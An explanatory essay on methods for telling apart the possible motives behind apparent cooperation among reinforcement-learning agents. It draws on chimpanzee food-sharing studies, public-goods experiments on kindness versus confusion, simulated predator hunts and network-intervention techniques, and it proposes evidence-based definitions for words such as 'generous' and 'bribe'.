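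The designers may be able to check the explanation based on Red's reward without an experiment, because they wrote the reward formula. If the formula counts only Red's own apples, Red gets no reward when Blue eats, so that isn't why Red leaves food. Researchers who test a commercial language model usually can't see the rewards its developer used, so they have to rely on tests with strangers.

A poor habit is hard to recognise from a few runs. If a habit develops in one run out of ten, researchers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Differences between runs don't prove that a habit is poor, because groups can settle on different but equally stable pecking orders. Retraining Red alone shows whether Red could do better while Blue stays the same. But both agents may be stuck in an arrangement that neither can improve alone, so researchers should also retrain the two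 together.

### Two explanations for the same recording

In one recording, Red eats the five nearest apples and walks to a second patch, where it eats eight more. Blue arrives at the first patch and eats the five remaining apples, which are further apart.

Red may have left because it could pick apples faster in the second patch. Or it may have learned that Blue raids the second patch whenever the first is empty, and given up five apples to protect eight. Both explanations fit the recording, but two tests would each give opposite results depending on which is correct.

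| Test | Red left for quicker picking | Red left apples to keep Blue away |
|---|---|---|
| Move the five distant apples next to Red | Red eats all ten | Red still leaves five |
| Build a wall that keeps Blue out of the second patch | Red still leaves five | Red eats all ten |

These predictions assume that Red keeps learning during the test. If the researchers freeze its policy, Red may keep leaving apples after the wall goes up, because it never learned what a wall does to Blue. A test on a frozen policy shows which features of the situation Red responds to, while continued training shows whether the behaviour still benefits Red under the new conditions. Researchers need both, because an agent can respond to a rival's presence out of a habit that no longer brings it any reward.

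A recording of a whole group can mislead in the same way. In the commons game, the harvest recovered while agents were removing one another from play, so trees full of apples don't necessarily show that agents are holding back.

### Favours and pressure among chimpanzees

Primatologists have long disagreed about whether a chimpanzee that lets another take its meat is returning a favour or avoiding trouble. They mostly compare who gives food to whom, because they can't retrain a chimpanzee or inspect its reward function.

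*Natural Cooperators* (Jaeggi and Gurven, 2013) sets two conditions for reciprocity in food sharing. The owner must have some control over who gets the food, and individuals must give more to the partners that give more to them (contingency). Under tolerated theft, by contrast, food goes to the most persistent beggars, such as those that are hungrier or stronger.

Contingency alone can be misleading, because two chimpanzees that spend all day together and pick up each other's scraps will both give and receive a lot without either doing the other a favour. Jaeggi and Gurven acknowledge that close partners may simply approach each other more often.

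UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Study the Genesis of Reciprocity in Food Sharing* describes an analysis that combined earlier studies of people and other primates. The link between giving and receiving remained significant after controlling for kinship, dominance and physical proximity. Reciprocity, kinship and tolerated theft had roughly equal effects. People tended to exchange food for food, while other primates exchanged it for services such as grooming or support in fights.

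This is good evidence that tolerated theft doesn't explain all food sharing. But statistical controls can account only for measured differences, and a correlation can't show whether an animal would stop giving if its partner stopped repaying it.

Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees share food for many reasons*, compared the explanations for food sharing in one experiment. They gave large frozen disks of fruit juice and peanuts to six captive groups, totalling 62 chimpanzees, in 95 sessions. One animal could hold a disk, but others could lick it or break pieces off.

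Chimpanzees that had food handed it over in only 8% of transfers. In 86%, they let another chimpanzee feed from the disk or collect fallen pieces, and the other 6% were thefts that the owner resisted. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that handing over food is typically even rarer, at 1–4% of food sharing among chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Most of the evidence therefore comes from transfers in which the owner does nothing, and these are the hardest to interpret.

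On average, chimpanzees that begged got food about once every 15 minutes, and those that didn't beg got food about once every 100 minutes. In a statistical model of the food that owners handed over, begging had a standardised effect of 0.81, difference in rank 0.79, kinship 0.66 and reciprocity 0.20. The effect of reciprocity was just short of statistical significance in this model, but significant in a version that included the strength of social bonds.

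Pressure from beggars therefore explained more of the sharing than past favours did. But owners also gave more to relatives for the same amount of begging, so they had some control over who got the food. Silk and colleagues suggest experiments that vary the amount of food, its quality and how easily one animal can monopolise it. These would be the chimpanzee equivalent of changing the supply of a resource and how hard it is to defend.

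Results can also differ between populations. In research that Silk and colleagues describe, male chimpanzees at two African sites gave more meat to males that had given them meat or supported them in fights. At a third site, Gombe in Tanzania, meat sharing was unrelated to grooming or time spent together, and the researcher concluded that owners shared to avoid the trouble of defending meat against persistent beggars.

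Reciprocity also varies between human groups. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports significant reciprocity in food sharing in three of six camps. Those three camps had more stable membership, but they were also about twice as large, and six camps are too few to separate the effects of stability and size. A researcher who had visited only one camp could have concluded either that hunter–gatherers reciprocate or that they don't, and an experimenter who relies on a single training run can make the same mistake.

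Even clear reciprocity can follow different rules. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* distinguishes helping anyone after receiving help from helping only the individual that gave it. With two animals, these rules produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to replace the partner to tell them apart. If Blue feeds Red and Green then replaces Blue, Red feeds Green under the first rule but not the second.

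### When confusion looks like kindness

Economists have a similar problem with the public-goods game. Each player can put money into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the group. Suppose a group has four members and each gets back 0.4 for every unit that anyone contributes. A player who contributes one unit loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 in total.

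People typically contribute 40–50% of their money at first and less in later rounds. One explanation is that they want to be fair, so they contribute if others do and stop when they meet free riders. Another is that many players don't understand the game at first and gradually learn that contributing loses them money.

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, separated kindness from confusion by grouping each participant with computers instead of other people. They told participants that their actions would not affect the computers' contributions. Contributing therefore could not help another person or encourage others to contribute.

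Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, used a similar comparison with 845 people. The participants stated how much they would contribute for each amount that the rest of the group might contribute, once for a group of people and once for a group of computers.

Conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, made up 76% of participants when they played with people and 69% when they played with computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and free-rode on computers, the pattern one would expect from someone who understood the game and cared about fairness to others. Some of those who matched the computers' contributions may have understood the game but followed a habit from everyday life. Even so, they weren't being fair to anybody, so the fact that they also matched other people's contributions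 is weak evidence of fairness.

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, asked how quickly confused players should learn to stop contributing. Learning is harder when a player's earnings depend mostly on what others do. If n is the size of the group and m, which is less than 1, is the return to each member per unit contributed, a player's influence over his or her own earnings is:

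influence = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(n − 1))

The researchers tested this with players who didn't know they were playing with other people. They could put virtual money into a "black box" and see what came out. The table shows how much of their money they were contributing after 16 rounds.

| Group size | Return per unit | Influence | Final contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Just over 50% |
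| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Just over 50% |

Players with low influence were still contributing half their money at the end, although they couldn't have been trying to help anyone. Someone who saw only their contributions might have called them generous.

Burton-Chellew and West then analysed 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions fell faster in games where players had more influence over their own earnings, as the learning explanation predicts. In ten games where contributing everything was best for both the player and the group, players contributed only 66% at first, which is hard to explain by kindness or self-interest unless some of them were confused.

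They conclude that people in general learn to help themselves in these games and aren't trying to help others. A comparison of averages can't establish this, because a group may contain both confused players and fair-minded ones. Other researchers have estimated that only 4–10% of players are confused, but they used the method that the experiment with computers later called into question.

An independent learner in a large group may take a long time to learn that leaving food reduces its reward, because its harvest depends mainly on the other agents. If agents of the same kind stop leaving food much sooner in smaller groups, slow learning is a more likely explanation for the food left in large groups than a preference for sharing.

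### Hunting together without sharing

Agents can also help one another without giving anything up. Tsutsui and colleagues used deep Q-networks to train simulated predators to chase prey. In some groups, all the predators shared the reward for a catch, and in others only the predator that made the catch was rewarded.

Sharing the reward made hunts more successful when there were two predators, but three predators did about as well whether or not they shared it. Predators sometimes used the edge of the arena and each other's movements to block the prey's escape, so one predator could make a catch easier for another just by being in the way.

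The predators had a discount factor of 0.9, so they gave little weight to rewards more than about ten steps ahead. They are unlikely to have helped one another in order to receive help in a later hunt.

A reviewer questioned whether "collaboration" and "cooperation" apply when the predators don't share a reward. Tsutsui and colleagues agreed that this might be a more limited form of cooperation. They compared it to groupers and giant moray eels, which hunt together but don't share their prey, though both may catch some over many hunts. The simulated predators also ended up dividing the prey between them, so a division of food can be a by-product of each agent hunting for itself.

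Researchers can measure such help by comparing a group's success rate with the rate expected if its members ignored one another. Suppose a lone predator succeeds in 30% of hunts. If three such predators have independent chances of success, at least one should succeed in about 66% of hunts (1 − 0.7³). A higher rate would show that the predators make one another's hunts easier, but it wouldn't show that any of them acts in order to help. To test that, researchers could give a predator the chance to drive prey towards a partner when doing so means giving up a catch of its own.

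### Inspecting a trained policy

Tsutsui and colleagues also looked inside the trained networks. In their original manuscript, they wrote that internal representations of distance "mediated" the joint hunting. A reviewer objected that the researchers had found only a correlation and would need to change those representations and see whether the hunting changed. They adopted more cautious wording.

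Another reviewer pointed out that a network may contain an implicit model of other agents even if nobody designed one. The researchers then claimed only that the predators had no explicit mechanism comparable to theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others.

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, developed policies that make such direct tests easier. The network must first estimate features that people can understand, such as a teammate's position or the direction it is facing, and then use these estimates to help choose an action. Researchers can replace one estimate with a false value during play and measure how much the agent's performance drops.

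If giving an agent false information about a teammate lowers the reward, the agent was relying on that teammate. If the reward doesn't change, the two were probably working side by side without coordinating. False information about the agent's own state can show that it is idle, because performance falls little if the agent was contributing little.

In a game of capture the flag, Grupen used these interventions to identify the roles of two teammates. One agent performed worse only when it had false information about the opposing attacker or its own team's flag, so it was probably defending. The other relied on information about both opponents and both flags, which suggested that it was attacking. In Cleanup, Grupen used the method to find a strong relationship between one agent's estimate of the nearest pollution and its estimate of which way another agent was facing. This suggests a dependence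 between the two agents that couldn't be detected from their total harvest.

In the apple patch, researchers could alter Red's network so that it registers Blue as absent. If Red still left five apples, it probably wasn't responding to Blue. If it ate all ten, Blue's presence mattered, but the result wouldn't show whether Red had been leaving apples to avoid an attack or to get something in return. To find out, the researchers would still need to disarm Blue or prevent it from giving anything back. Altering the network can also put it in a situation that never arose in training, so a drop in performance may partly reflect general disruption.

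Grupen also measured how much information teammates passed to one another through their movements alone. Pursuers that had learned sophisticated teamwork exchanged up to 0.375 bits per step, while less coordinated teams exchanged less. This measure can detect coordination that is hard to see. It can't show whether one agent is giving something up for another, because two rivals that constantly dodge each other also respond to each other's movements.

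### Words that imply a motive

Unlike "cooperation", words such as "generous", "bribe" and "intentional" imply something about the agent's reasons. They can be useful shorthand. In the Trading Game, if Pink's greens are a bribe, Pink should keep them when Orange can't interfere, which we couldn't predict from the description "Pink left food near a rival".

"Bribe" suggests that Pink understands what Orange wants, and "generous" suggests that an agent cares about its rival's welfare. But an agent can learn the same actions because they brought it more reward, without understanding or caring about the other agent.

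Biologists have partly solved this problem by defining such words in terms of evidence. Jaeggi and Gurven define contingency strictly as a statistical relationship between giving and receiving. In UC Santa Barbara's account of their work, Jaeggi adds that reciprocity doesn't require conscious expectations or detailed scorekeeping. It could arise if animals let only their friends take food.

Researchers could define motive words for learning agents in the same way, as in this table.

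| Word | What the agent must do | What this wouldn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Leave food it could have eaten to a stranger that can neither harm nor repay it | That it cares about the stranger |
| Bribe | Leave food only when a rival could interfere, and thereby reduce the interference | That it understands the rival's aims |
| Intentional | Find another way to the same result when its usual way stops working | That it is aware of having a goal |

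The main objection is that readers will still think of a word's ordinary meaning, especially when a summary omits the definition. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting the test result alongside the word. "Pink paid Orange, which blocked the trade when the payment stopped" is longer than "Pink bribed Orange" but much clearer about the evidence.

This kind of definition works well for "bribe", since researchers can test each part of it, but "generous" is more awkward. If an agent's reward counts only its own apples, giving food to a stranger that can't return the favour lowers that reward, and further training should eliminate the behaviour. Calling such an agent "generous" would mean that it had failed to learn. The word makes more sense for agents whose rewards include other agents' rewards.

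The Trading Game experiments don't provide enough evidence to call Pink's behaviour "intentional", because Pink may have learned its moves as a fixed sequence. To test this, researchers could block the square where Pink usually leaves its greens. If Pink left the greens somewhere else that drew Orange away, this would suggest that its behaviour was directed at keeping Orange away from the trade. The obstacle would have to be new to Pink, because an agent that had met it in training could have learned a second fixed sequence.
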